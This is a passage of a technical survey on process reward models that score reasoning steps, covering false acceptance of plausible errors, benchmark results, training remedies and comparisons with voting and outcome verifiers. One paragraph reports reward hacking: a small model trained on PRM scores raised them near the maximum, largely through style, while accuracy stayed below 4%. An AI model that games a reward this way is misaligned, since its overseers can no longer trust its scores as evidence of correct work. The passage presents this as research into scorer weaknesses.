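*Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) uses such changes in value as step scores. Unlike the minimum, product or mean, their sum over a passage does not depend on how the passage is divided into steps, because the intermediate values cancel.

Other methods place the cuts by rule:

- *ATTNPO* (2026) starts a new step at "Wait" and similar words wherever they occur, but at "First" or "Therefore" only after a blank line. This keeps a doubt separate from the claim it concerns.
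- *PRPO* (2026) cuts at peaks of token entropy and has a PRM score each piece. Since many peaks reflect wording, a cut could fall inside a claim, and a PRM trained on complete lines may score the fragments badly.
- *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses windows of roughly equal length. A window earns credit only if it raises the model's confidence in the correct answer above the level after every earlier window, so a model gains nothing by making an error and then merely recovering from it.

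Step boundaries seem to matter less when only the last step's score counts. Yang and colleagues had four PRMs each choose among ten solutions to every AIME 2024 problem, with at most two of the ten correct. Splitting the solutions at reflection words instead of blank lines changed each PRM's result by no more than one problem out of 30.

### What the visible text leaves out

All of this assumes that the whole trace is available. *TRACES* studied only open models because the providers of many closed models, such as OpenAI's o3, show only summaries of the thinking. A summary of the longer jacket trace might read, "I applied the two discounts in turn and got $48." A PRM would rightly accept that sentence, but its score would apply only to the summary, which omits that the model first reached 44 and how it revised that answer.

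Even a full trace may be an incomplete record of the computation. Gani and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that reasoning traces are often only weakly coupled to the process that produces the answer. In *TRACES*, the models could often give the correct answer long before they finished writing. This is consistent with weak coupling, but it is equally consistent with the models actually using the rest of the trace to check their answers.

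A model could also correct itself without writing the correction down. Suppose the jacket trace went straight from "60 minus 16 is 44" to "The answer is 48". A grader should mark step 3 as wrong and the last step as unsupported, because the text gives no reason for 48. Both scores would be correct for the text, but neither would show whether the model had recalculated the discount internally or guessed.

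## Steps that look right but are wrong

Most scorers will mark down a garbled line or a slip in addition. A wrong step is harder to catch when it reads like sound reasoning and has no visible slip, but is false or does not follow from the earlier steps. A scorer that passes such a step makes a false acceptance. The table gives five common kinds of such steps, using the jacket question where it fits.

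| Kind of error | Example | What is right about it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong base or premise | "20% of 80 is 16", when the second cut applies to $60 | The arithmetic |
| Misread question | "The answer is 32", the amount saved instead of the price | Every calculation |
| Unstated assumption | "Shops round to the nearest $5, so the jacket costs $50" | The rounding |
| Invalid inference between true lines | "2, 4 and 6 have even squares, so every even number has an even square" | Both statements |
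| Inherited error | "60 minus 16 is 44", after the wrong second cut | The subtraction |

Checking the visible arithmetic catches none of these errors. A reader has to compare the step with the question to find the wrong base or the misread question. The inference about squares is wrong because three cases don't cover every even number, which is easy to miss because the conclusion is true. Token entropy may be low throughout. A correct final answer can also hide the error, as it did in some of Mavi and colleagues' calculator problems.

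Calculation errors are a small minority of errors in some fields. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people classify the first error in each flawed solution from a benchmark of 3,595 solutions to science and logic questions. Logical errors made up 65.1%, false outside knowledge 12.1%, contradictions of the question 9.4% and calculation errors 8.8%. But the mix depends on the subject, and in chemistry 46.5% of first errors were calculation errors.

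### ProcessBench and PRMBench

Researchers mostly test step scores on two benchmarks. ProcessBench contains math solutions by 12 models, with an average of 7.1 steps. Experts marked the first errors, which a scorer has to find. A PRM's prediction is the first step it scores below a threshold, often 0.5, as in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

The benchmark's F1 is the harmonic mean of a scorer's accuracy on sound solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones, so a scorer can't do well by passing everything. On the olympiad-level Omni-MATH problems, the general mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct recognised 96.3% of the sound solutions but located the error in only 19.0% of the flawed ones. Its F1 was 31.7, while the plain average of the two accuracies is 57.7. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* also observes that detecting errors is generally harder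 than recognising correct solutions.

PRMBench's developers had language models insert faulty steps of chosen types into solutions, and people checked that each fault was of the intended type. The solutions average 13.4 steps. Planting errors gives control over their type but makes them somewhat less realistic. The overall score, PRMScore, is the simple average of an F1 for wrong steps and an F1 for right ones. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) contrasts this with the harmonic mean used in ProcessBench.

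The next table combines results from Sun and colleagues and from *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-3.8-flash reasoned at length before answering.

| Scorer | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B (2023) | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B (2024) | 42.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 61.9 | 66.8 |
| o1-mini (2024) | 87.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (2025) | 73.5 | 65.5 |
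| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (2025) | 78.3 | – |
| GenPRM-7B (2025) | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| GPRM-14B (2026) | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 80.1 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 81.0 | – |
| Gemini-3.8-flash (2026) | 84.4 | – |

PRMs improved greatly between 2023 and early 2025 but have changed little on ProcessBench since. GPRM has the best PRMBench result here, but its ProcessBench comparison omits the Qwen team's two released PRMs, the larger of which scores higher than GPRM. No newer model in the table reaches o1-mini's 87.9, but this is weak evidence of a decline because prompts and sampling differ between papers.

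Results on mathematics overstate how well PRMs do elsewhere. Sun and colleagues computed the same F1 on their science and logic solutions. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM averaged 37.4, while Gemini-3.8-flash averaged 64.4. They also measured how often a scorer passed every step up to and including the first error. The next table shows the average rate for the four best PRMs and for the four best language models, which answered without extended reasoning in this comparison.

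| Type of first error | Missed by PRMs | Missed by language models |
|---|---|---|
| False outside knowledge | 67.2% | 28.9% |
| Contradiction of the question | 51.2% | 22.1% |
| Calculation | 54.7% | 36.3% |
| Logic | 50.5% | 25.1% |
| All | 52.7% | 26.6% |

Three of these PRMs have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they probably contain less knowledge of biology and physics than the language models. But the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM also missed 72.5% of the knowledge errors, so size is not the whole explanation. The language models raised more false alarms than the PRMs. GPT-5.5 missed only 18.1% of first errors, but it flagged a sound step before the error in another 41.7% of flawed solutions.

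Failed agent runs are even harder to judge. *CatchBench* (2026) tests whether language models can identify the decisive mistake in a run. Every run in the test had failed, so the models only had to find where. GPT-5.5 named the right step in 45.2% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each scored between 45.2% and 50.0%.

### What PRMs pass and what they reject

An F1 score doesn't show whether a scorer tends to accept wrong steps or reject correct ones, so *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports the two kinds of error separately on PRMBench. The last column of the table is the average of the other two, and a scorer that guesses at random would get 50%.

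| Scorer | Right steps passed | Wrong steps rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 63.0% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 58.4% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 67.1% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 70.6% |

The Qwen PRM passes 69.3% of wrong steps. This is hard to see from its PRMScore of 65.5, which averages the F1 on right steps and the F1 on wrong steps. The published rates imply that about 86% of the steps in the test are right, which puts those F1s at roughly 92 and 39. A scorer that passed every step would get a PRMScore of about 46, almost as high as the Math-Shepherd PRM's 47.0.

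The same figures show that a pass from the Qwen PRM only slightly lowers the chance that a step is wrong, from 14% for a step picked at random from the test to 10.6% for one the PRM has passed.

GenPRM-7B errs in the opposite direction, by undercrediting steps, although Agrawal and colleagues describe overcrediting as common to both kinds of PRM. Its average is almost the same as the Qwen PRM's, so much of their difference may come from different thresholds for counting a step as correct.

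There is also reason to doubt the GenPRM figures. Agrawal and colleagues report a PRMScore of 50.5 for GenPRM, while *GPRM* lists 67.4 for the same model. On ProcessBench, GenPRM recognised 76% to 93% of sound solutions, depending on the source of the problems. If it had a 48% chance of rejecting each correct step, independently of the others, a sound seven-step solution would pass only about 1% of the time. The low score may be due more to how Agrawal and colleagues ran the model than to a general tendency to reject correct steps.

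### Too many right steps in the training data

Agrawal and colleagues attribute false acceptance partly to an imbalance in PRM800K, the human-labelled training set, where 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the traces are free of errors. A single error makes the whole trace wrong, so a trace with three correct steps followed by a wrong one counts as flawed even though 75% of its labels are positive.

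A PRM trained with cross-entropy on these labels should give a score of 0.73 to a step when it has no evidence about whether the step is right, and that score passes a threshold of 0.5. Suppose the step has a feature that is twice as common in wrong steps as in right ones. The odds that the step is right fall from 2.7 to 1.36, which lowers the score to 0.58, and the step still passes. If the PRM had been trained on equal numbers of right and wrong steps, a step with the same feature would score 0.33 and fail.

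This would explain why doubtful steps pass, but it mainly explains where the scores lie relative to the threshold. Raising the threshold would then be a remedy, though it would also cause more false alarms. The PRM800K figures also don't describe the Qwen PRM's training data, which had filtered rollout labels. That data probably had a similar surplus of steps labelled correct, since Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team deleted every step after the first one labelled wrong.

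Agrawal and colleagues tested this explanation more directly by training the Qwen PRM further on matched pairs, each with one right and one wrong continuation of the same prefix, so that the two classes were equally common. With the ordinary loss, which treats each step separately, false acceptance fell only from 69.3% to 67.3%. A larger set of 132,000 pairs gave 67.0%. A loss that compares the two steps in each pair lowered the rate to 61.8% on the same data as the first run, which shows that those data were enough to change the PRM. Class imbalance is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

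Wrong training labels are another likely cause, because rollout-based labeling can mark wrong steps as correct. The Qwen team tested PRMs on ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step, where such mislabeling is most likely. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels handled 3.8% of them correctly. The figure was 22.2% with the team's own rollout labels, 26.2% with a judge model's labels, and 38.2% with human labels.

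### Style, consistency and the question

Another explanation is that PRMs might respond to fluent mathematical prose, or to agreement between the lines of a trace, without checking whether the reasoning answers the question. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested this by editing ProcessBench solutions and their questions. Some edits kept the meaning, and others broke the reasoning or its link to the question. The table gives the average change in trace score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is the minimum step score for the Qwen PRM and the last step score for the Skywork PRM, both with 7 billion parameters.

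| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the steps wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the steps terser | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Substitute an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption into a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |

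Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs work as fluency detectors. The table only partly supports this. Rewording hardly changes the scores, so neither PRM depends much on exact phrasing, although every reworded version was still fluent. The Qwen PRM's scores also change sharply, on average, in response to changed numbers and false assumptions, which leave the prose just as fluent. But while many solutions with a false assumption lost nearly all their score, many others lost almost nothing.

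The Skywork PRM reacts only mildly to false assumptions, possibly because it was trained to estimate the probability of success, and an assumption that the rest of the solution never uses doesn't change the answer. In the paper's example, a solution about remainders gains the phrase "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" and then continues as before. A score of step correctness should count this as an error, but it may not lower the probability of success.

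The results for unrelated questions are harder to interpret because the paper's text and table disagree. According to the text, the Skywork PRM reliably penalises the mismatch and the Qwen PRM mostly misses it, but the averages in the table slightly favour the Qwen PRM. Either way, at least one PRM often gives a high score to a solution to a different problem.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had earlier found a similar pattern. They removed or altered parts of the input and recorded how much the score changed. Removing the question generally had the smallest effect, and removing all the working and leaving only the final answer had the largest. Changing the numbers in the question changed the score more than removing the question did.

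They also checked how the edits affect which answer a PRM chooses. The next table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks when a PRM picks one of several traces.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 16 traces | Llama-3.2-1B, 8 traces |
|---|---|---|
| PRM | Skywork, 1.5B | RLHFlow, 8B |
| One trace, no choice | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Chosen with the question | 66.5% | 33.0% |
| Chosen without the question | 66.1% | 31.1% |
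| Chosen with an unrelated question | 65.4% | 23.2% |

Without the question, the PRMs kept about four fifths of the gain from choosing. Xu and colleagues infer that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent without really understanding the problem. A milder reading is that a PRM can often reconstruct the question from the trace, because solutions usually restate the numbers and the goal. An unrelated question does harm because it conflicts with the trace.

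Under both explanations, the PRMs react to visible conflicts, such as when the question puts Jeff's work 8 miles away and the solution puts it 3 miles away. Step 3 of the jacket trace has no such conflict, since 80 and 20% both appear in the question and the arithmetic is right. A trace that restated the problem as two cuts from the original price would be fully consistent with itself. The consistency explanation therefore predicts which wrong steps will pass, while the imbalance explanation concerns how readily a PRM passes any doubtful step, and both may be partly right.

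High scores become even less informative when a model is trained to obtain them. Tiwari and colleagues used PRM scores as the reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems. The scores rose close to the maximum, while the share of right answers stayed below 4%. With one PRM, rewording the traces without changing their mathematics removed 43% of the gain in score, so style accounted for a large part of that gain. The high scores for wrong traces are false acceptances, which count as evidence against the PRMs whatever the model could have learned. The low accuracy alone is not such evidence, because a model this small could hardly have learned to solve AIME problems under any reward.

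### A ceiling on best-of-N

Sampling more traces doesn't cure false acceptance. Agrawal and colleagues show this for a simplified scorer that passes or rejects whole traces, with the system picking at random among those that pass. Let p be the share of traces that are correct and a the false-acceptance rate, and suppose for now that every correct trace passes. Of all traces, a share p is correct and passes, and a share (1 − p) × a is wrong and passes. The chance that a passing trace is correct is therefore

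p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × a)

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one trace passes, but it doesn't change the share of passing traces that are correct. As N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches that share and never exceeds it.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 traces are correct. With a = 0.693, the Qwen PRM's rate on PRMBench, 485 of the 700 wrong traces pass along with the 300 correct ones, so the ceiling is 300 ÷ 785, or 0.38. With a = 0.471, the rate after the training described below, 330 wrong traces pass and the ceiling is 0.48. The ceiling would be 1 if no wrong traces passed.

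Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false alarms only slow the search, while false acceptances limit its accuracy. If 30% of traces are correct, and a scorer rejects half of these along with every wrong trace, each trace has a 15% chance of being correct and passing. The system then finds a correct one among 16 traces 93% of the time, and more samples bring this arbitrarily close to 100%.

That conclusion needs a qualification, because real scorers make both kinds of error. If a share b of the correct traces fails, the ceiling becomes

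p × (1 − b) ÷ (p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × a)

so false alarms lower it too whenever a is above zero. The training that reduced false acceptance to 47.1% also reduced the share of right steps that pass from 95.4% to 87.3%. With both changes included, the ceiling rises from 0.37 to 0.44 instead of from 0.38 to 0.48.

These numbers are only illustrations, since the rates come from single steps and the formula applies to whole traces. Under the minimum rule, a trace with three wrong steps passes only if all three pass, which happens 33% of the time with a false-acceptance rate of 0.693 and independent errors. A sound trace of ten steps passes only if all ten pass, which happens 62% of the time if each step passes with probability 0.954.

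Real systems also pick the trace with the highest score instead of choosing at random among passing traces. Accuracy can exceed the ceiling if higher-scoring traces above the threshold are still more likely to be correct, but it can fall as N grows if the most convincing wrong traces get the highest scores.

### Training on plausible errors

PRISM, the method that Agrawal and colleagues propose, applies a pairwise, or contrastive, loss to two possible next steps from the same prefix:

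loss = −log σ(score of right step − score of wrong step), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x))

Suppose that after "The price is 60", the step "20% of 60 is 12" scores 0.85 and the step "20% of 80 is 16" scores 0.80. The pairwise loss is 0.67, and widening the gap between the scores from 0.05 to 0.5 reduces it to 0.47. Scores trained with this loss, like those trained with other pairwise losses, can rank steps but are not probabilities.

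PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. To get more without new labels, the researchers used later steps from the same trace as wrong continuations, one kind of what they call hard negatives. In the jacket example, "The answer is 48" would be a hard negative directly after step 2, because it is relevant and true but comes too early. Training moved from pairs with large score gaps to pairs with small ones.

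| Training of the Qwen PRM | Wrong steps passed | Right steps passed | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 69.3% | 95.4% | 65.5 |
| Ordinary loss, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 94.0% | 65.6 |
| Contrastive loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 92.4% | 67.0 |
| PRISM, 132,000 pairs | 47.1% | 87.3% | 68.0 |

A stricter threshold alone doesn't explain the improvement on PRMBench, because the average of the rates at which the PRM passed right steps and rejected wrong ones rose from 63.0% to 70.1%. ProcessBench shows no such improvement. On its OlympiadBench part, the PRM located the error in 58.5% of flawed solutions, up from 54.6%, but its accuracy on sound solutions fell from 85.5% to 72.6%, which lowered F1 from 66.7 to 64.8. F1 was nearly unchanged on GSM8K and MATH and slightly lower on Omni-MATH.

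One reason may be the choice of pairs. The researchers discarded every pair in which the wrong step scored higher than the right one, because such comparisons were too hard to learn from reliably. Those pairs contain the clearest examples of wrong steps that look right by their PRM scores. Hard negatives that are true but premature can't replace them, since they train the PRM to score steps lower for skipping working, not for being false.

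The effect on later uses is also mixed. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of up to 33% in best-of-N selection and 22% when the PRM guides the search step by step. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PRISM as the reward, instead of the original PRM, raised accuracy from 31.2% to 42.5% on GSM8K and from 14.2% to 15.8% on MATH-500, but lowered it from 5.0% to 4.0% on OlympiadBench.

Adversarial training generates new plausible errors as the PRM improves. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains one language model to rewrite correct steps so that they become wrong, and a PRM to tell whether each step is right. The rewriting model earns a point for a wrong step that the PRM passes, earns nothing for one that the PRM catches, and loses a point if the step is still right. The PRM gains or loses a point depending on whether its verdict is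 correct. Half of the PRM's training steps come from reference solutions, and the other half come from current and earlier versions of the rewriting model. The earlier versions are included so that the PRM can still catch older errors.

This method needs an automatic way to tell whether a rewritten step is wrong. Juneja and colleagues compare each rewritten step with the reference solution by similarity, the names and numbers it contains, and the order of its operations. A correct step that uses an unusual approach could fail this comparison, and the PRM would then learn to reject it.

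Juneja and colleagues claim that using their PRM to guide other models raises accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest earlier PRM method, and by 5.3 points on problems unlike the training data. The individual results better support the claim about unfamiliar problems. With GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy rose from 84.3% under the earlier method to 89.4% on OlympiadBench, but was 91.4% against 91.6% on MATH500, which resembles the training data. The size of the average gain is less certain because the paper reports an average of 72.6% for the earlier method with Gemma-3-27B, although the plain mean of its five results is 79.9%. Solver accuracy also doesn't show which kinds of error the PRM has learned to detect.

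GPRM changes the input instead of the loss. When it judges a step, it also receives the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. It then writes a short analysis of whether the step agrees with earlier steps, whether later steps support it, whether it is valid on its own, and whether it helps answer the question. The last check directly addresses misread questions, and the earlier verdicts should help with inherited errors. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues report that adding the later steps reduced the share of cases where the PRM misplaced the first error from 37.6% to 15.7%. During a step-by-step search, however, the system has to complete each candidate trace before GPRM can score its next step.

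## Step scores against answer agreement and outcome verifiers

A PRM that misses many wrong steps can still help pick right answers. Two simpler methods can also pick answers: counting how many traces reach each answer, and training a model to judge whole solutions. Step labels are expensive, so PRMs have to be compared with both.

### What each method computes

The vote share of an answer is the number of traces that reach it divided by the number sampled. If 7 of 10 traces end at 48, its vote share is 0.7. Majority voting picks the answer with the largest share, and that share can serve as a confidence score for the answer. All traces with the same answer get the same score, so the vote share can't distinguish a sound derivation of 48 from a flawed one. The method also needs answers that a program can match, which excludes proofs.

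An outcome verifier scores one trace at a time, using every step as input. Its training label is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, so its score estimates the chance that the answer is right. Lightman and colleagues' outcome verifier is trained to predict after each token whether the final answer will be right, and its last prediction is the trace's score. A generative outcome verifier writes a critique of the solution, then gives a single verdict.

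A weighted vote adds up scores instead of counting traces:

weight of an answer = sum of the scores of all traces that reach it

The scores can come from an outcome verifier, a PRM or any other method. Dividing an answer's weight by the total weight of all answers gives a weighted share between 0 and 1.

| Method | Traces needed to score an answer | Training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | Several | None |
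| Outcome verifier | One | Whether final answers are right |
| PRM | One | Usually labels for individual steps |
| Weighted vote | Several | Whatever its scores require |

### Three rules, three answers

Suppose a model answers the jacket question six times. Three traces take both cuts from the original price and reach 44, two reach the right answer, 48, and one gives the amount saved, 32, instead of the price. A scorer rates them as follows:

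| Answer | Trace scores | Votes | Highest score | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 48 | 0.80, 0.75 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.55 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The majority vote picks 44, best-of-N picks 32 and the weighted vote picks 48. If no vote is tied, all three methods can disagree only when there are at least six traces. The weighted vote's answer needs at least two traces to outweigh the highest-scoring trace, and the majority answer then needs at least three.

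The majority vote fails here because the model repeats one mistake. Best-of-N fails because the scorer gives its highest score to a misreading with clean arithmetic. The weighted vote avoids both problems only because the scorer gives the repeated mistake low scores. If the three traces that end at 44 had scored 0.55 each, their total would have been 1.65, and the weighted vote would have picked 44, as the majority vote did.

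### Two early comparisons

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared the methods on GSM8K, using 96 traces per question from a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured final-answer error and reasoning error, which is the share of correct-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. They trained the solver either by having it imitate worked solutions or by rewarding it for correct final answers.

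| Solver training | Choice of answer | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Worked solutions | Vote weighted by outcome verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | Vote weighted by PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Final answers | Vote weighted by outcome verifier | 16.6% | 12.4% |

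With the same solver, the outcome verifier and the PRM performed similarly on both measures. Annotators checked 200 solutions per system, so the difference between reasoning error rates of 4.4% and 3.5% is about two solutions. Reasoning error differed much more between the two ways of training the solver. The solver rewarded only for final answers got nearly as many answers right as the other solver, but more often used wrong steps to reach them.

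The experiment was a weak test of whether a PRM can outperform an outcome verifier. The PRM had human labels for only 1,560 solutions, and its training started from the outcome verifier's parameters. The outcome verifier had also learned to approximate step correctness without step labels. Its predictions after each step agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the final answer internally. They warn that the finding may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

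Lightman and colleagues used far more step labels and the harder MATH problems. With 1,860 traces per problem, their PRM picked a right answer for 78.2% of the 500 test problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome verifier and 69.6% for the majority vote. The PRM's advantage grew with the number of traces. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome verifier, unlike the PRM, became slightly less accurate with more traces, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong trace that the outcome verifier scores highly.

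The two scorers had different training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. A second experiment with smaller models isolates this effect better. The large PRM labelled the same solutions in two ways. One method labelled each step up to the first error, and the other labelled the whole solution as right only if every step passed. The only difference was whether the labels showed where the error was. The scorer trained on step labels picked answers better at every training set size. This is the best evidence that training on the location of errors helps a model learn to judge solutions.

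The PRM also led on 234 questions from recent examinations, where it was right on 72.9%, the outcome verifier on 63.8% and the majority vote on 61.3%. The outcome verifier beat the majority vote on the competition mathematics questions but did worse than the vote in calculus, chemistry and physics.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and the earlier ones from Uesato and colleagues to the amount of step labelling. Their results suggest that a small number of step labels is about as useful as a large number of outcome labels, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues made.

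### Newer PRMs against a simple vote

Most PRMs that followed did not beat the majority vote. Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team used each of 11 PRMs to choose one of eight traces by the product of its step scores. Nine of the 11 did worse than the majority vote over the same eight traces when a 7-billion-parameter model generated them, and ten did worse when a 72-billion-parameter model did. The next table shows results for the team's own two PRMs and its outcome verifier. The best-of-8 figures are accuracies averaged over seven benchmarks, and the best-of-64 figures are averaged over six partly different ones.

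| Choice of answer | Best of 8, 7B solver | Best of 8, 72B solver | Best of 64, 7B solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.2% | 70.2% | 56.3% |
| PRM, 7B | 67.6% | 69.9% | 56.1% |
| PRM, 72B | 69.3% | 70.7% | 59.2% |
| Outcome verifier, 72B | 68.9% | 70.8% | 60.5% |
| Any of the traces is right | 74.7% | 77.5% | 76.3% |

The large PRM and the outcome verifier of the same size perform almost equally. The outcome verifier's lead when choosing among 64 traces depends on one small benchmark, AIME 2024, where it was right on 11 of 30 problems and the PRM on 7. Without AIME, the PRM leads 66.3% to 65.3%. All the methods score well below the last row, so the traces often contain a right answer that no method picks.

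PRMs that differ widely in their ability to find errors may differ little in how well they help choose answers. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* used ten PRMs to choose among eight traces by the score of the last step, and average accuracy was between 60.0% and 60.8% for all ten. They included an RLHFlow PRM with a ProcessBench F1 of 26.6 and the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM with 73.5. The paper concludes that a PRM can be useful without locating errors perfectly. However, Zhang and colleagues used the same rule on a wider set of benchmarks and found a gap of three points between those two PRMs, so better error detection may still help somewhat in choosing answers.

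Scorers have less room to improve accuracy when the solver is stronger. The unsupervised PRM helped small models most, and majority voting was hard to beat for larger ones. In the DeepConf experiments, for example, majority voting with GPT-OSS-120B missed only about one in 30 AIME25 problems. None of the PRM comparisons above uses a 2026 reasoning model as the solver, so they do not establish how much step scores would help such a model on problems it still gets wrong.

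### Outside mathematics

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of scorer under one training procedure. They were outcome verifiers and PRMs, each in a version that scored directly and a version that wrote a critique first. On mathematics, with human step labels, the direct PRM beat the direct outcome verifier, and the scorers that wrote critiques beat those that did not. Both results matched earlier work.

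The ranking changed on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. The direct PRM and the direct outcome verifier performed about equally, and the PRM that wrote critiques was not competitive. The outcome verifier that wrote critiques was the most reliable and improved results in every subject. The overall pattern was the same on graduate-level science, medical and legal questions.

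Label quality also differed between the two settings. People labelled the mathematics steps, but a language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, labelled the MMLU-Pro steps, while the outcome labels came from an answer key in both cases. The experiment therefore compares noisy step labels with mostly accurate outcome labels. Developers usually face this choice outside mathematics, where expert step labels are expensive, but the result doesn't show that PRMs would perform worse than outcome verifiers if both kinds of label were equally good.

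### Do step scores use more information?

An outcome verifier receives the same text as a PRM and learns to estimate the probability that the answer is right given the question and the trace. The true probability is the best possible prediction from that text, so no combination of step scores computed from the same text can improve on it. Step scores therefore don't have to predict the answer better than one score for the whole trace, although the case for PRMs often starts from the idea that they must because they contain more information. The extra information is in the training labels, which can help a PRM learn from fewer examples under certain conditions.

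The step labels must be accurate. When Lee and colleagues added simulated errors to the labels in mathematics, the direct PRM was particularly sensitive to them, while the outcome verifier that wrote critiques still performed well. The PRM that wrote critiques also tolerated the errors in mathematics, so noisy labels alone don't explain its poor results on MMLU-Pro. Lee and colleagues attribute those results to how they selected its training critiques. They kept a critique only if its verdicts matched the labels on every step up to the first error, whereas an outcome verifier's critique had to match just one label. If each verdict has a 95% chance of matching, a critique of five correct steps is kept 77% of the time and a critique of 20 only 36% of the time, so the PRM learns mostly from short traces. On MMLU-Pro, they kept 94,156 critiques for the PRM and 171,780 for the outcome verifier,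 while in mathematics the numbers were nearly equal.

Errors in the step scores must not accumulate. Lee and colleagues show mathematically and in experiments that a PRM's risk of misjudging a trace grows with the number of steps. Suppose a PRM flags 3% of correct steps and passes 40% of wrong ones, and a trace passes only if all its steps do. A correct 40-step trace then passes about 30% of the time, as does a ten-step trace with one wrong step. The PRM can't tell the long correct solution from the short wrong one, even though it is informative about each step. An outcome verifier gives one verdict per trace, so its errors don't multiply across steps, although it may also be less accurate on long traces.

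The rule for combining step scores must suit those scores. Lee and colleagues found only small differences between the minimum, mean, product and last score, so a better choice among these four would have improved their PRMs' results only slightly. All four can still lose information that a comparison of whole solutions would use. Zhang and colleagues had language models choose among eight solutions, either by the share of steps the model judged correct or by a knockout tournament between whole solutions. With QwQ-32B-Preview as the judge and the 7-billion-parameter solver, the share of correct steps gave 65.3% and the tournament 67.6%. The tournament did better in three of the four combinations of judge and solver. One likely reason is that many solutions tie when the judge passes all their steps, whereas a tournament always produces a winner.

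Finally, step correctness must be a good guide to whether the answer is right. Suppose only one of eight traces reaches the right answer, and it contains a false remark that the answer doesn't depend on. A perfect step scorer would reject all eight, while an outcome verifier could still pick the right one. Zhang and colleagues note that a better PRM can likewise do worse on best-of-N tests, which check only the answer, because it correctly gives low scores to flawed solutions with right answers. Such solutions are common on olympiad-level problems.

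### The cost of checking

A comparison at the same number of traces leaves out the computation that the scorer needs. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, include it. They compare the majority vote with a generative outcome verifier that writes several critiques of each solution, and use the same size of model for solving and checking. With S solutions, V critiques of each, and critiques λ times as long as solutions, the computation is proportional to

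S × (1 + λ × V)

In their main experiment, λ was 2. Eight solutions with 32 critiques each therefore take as much computation as 520 solutions without critiques.

With 32 critiques per solution, the verifier matched the majority vote using a quarter as many solutions from Llama-3.1-8B on MATH. At equal computation, the vote did better. The verifier needed 8 times as much computation to match the vote, and 128 times as much to exceed the vote's best result by 3.8%. The test set had 128 problems, so that gain is only about five problems if the figure is in percentage points. The vote stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and using more computation for checking became worthwhile only beyond that point. The hardest problems benefited most, with relative gains of up to 30%. Singhi and colleagues report the same overall pattern for other models, including the reasoning model QwQ-32B.

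These results apply to scorers that write long critiques, whereas a PRM with a classification head processes the finished trace only once. By the same count, a model uses about as many operations to process a token as a model of the same size uses to generate one, so scoring with a PRM as large as the solver roughly doubles the computation. But when the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM scores eight traces from a 7-billion-parameter solver, the total computation is about the same as for sampling 90 traces. It would therefore be fairer to compare this PRM with a vote over 90 traces than with a vote over eight. The count overstates the delay, however, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished trace in parallel but must generate a new trace one token at a time.

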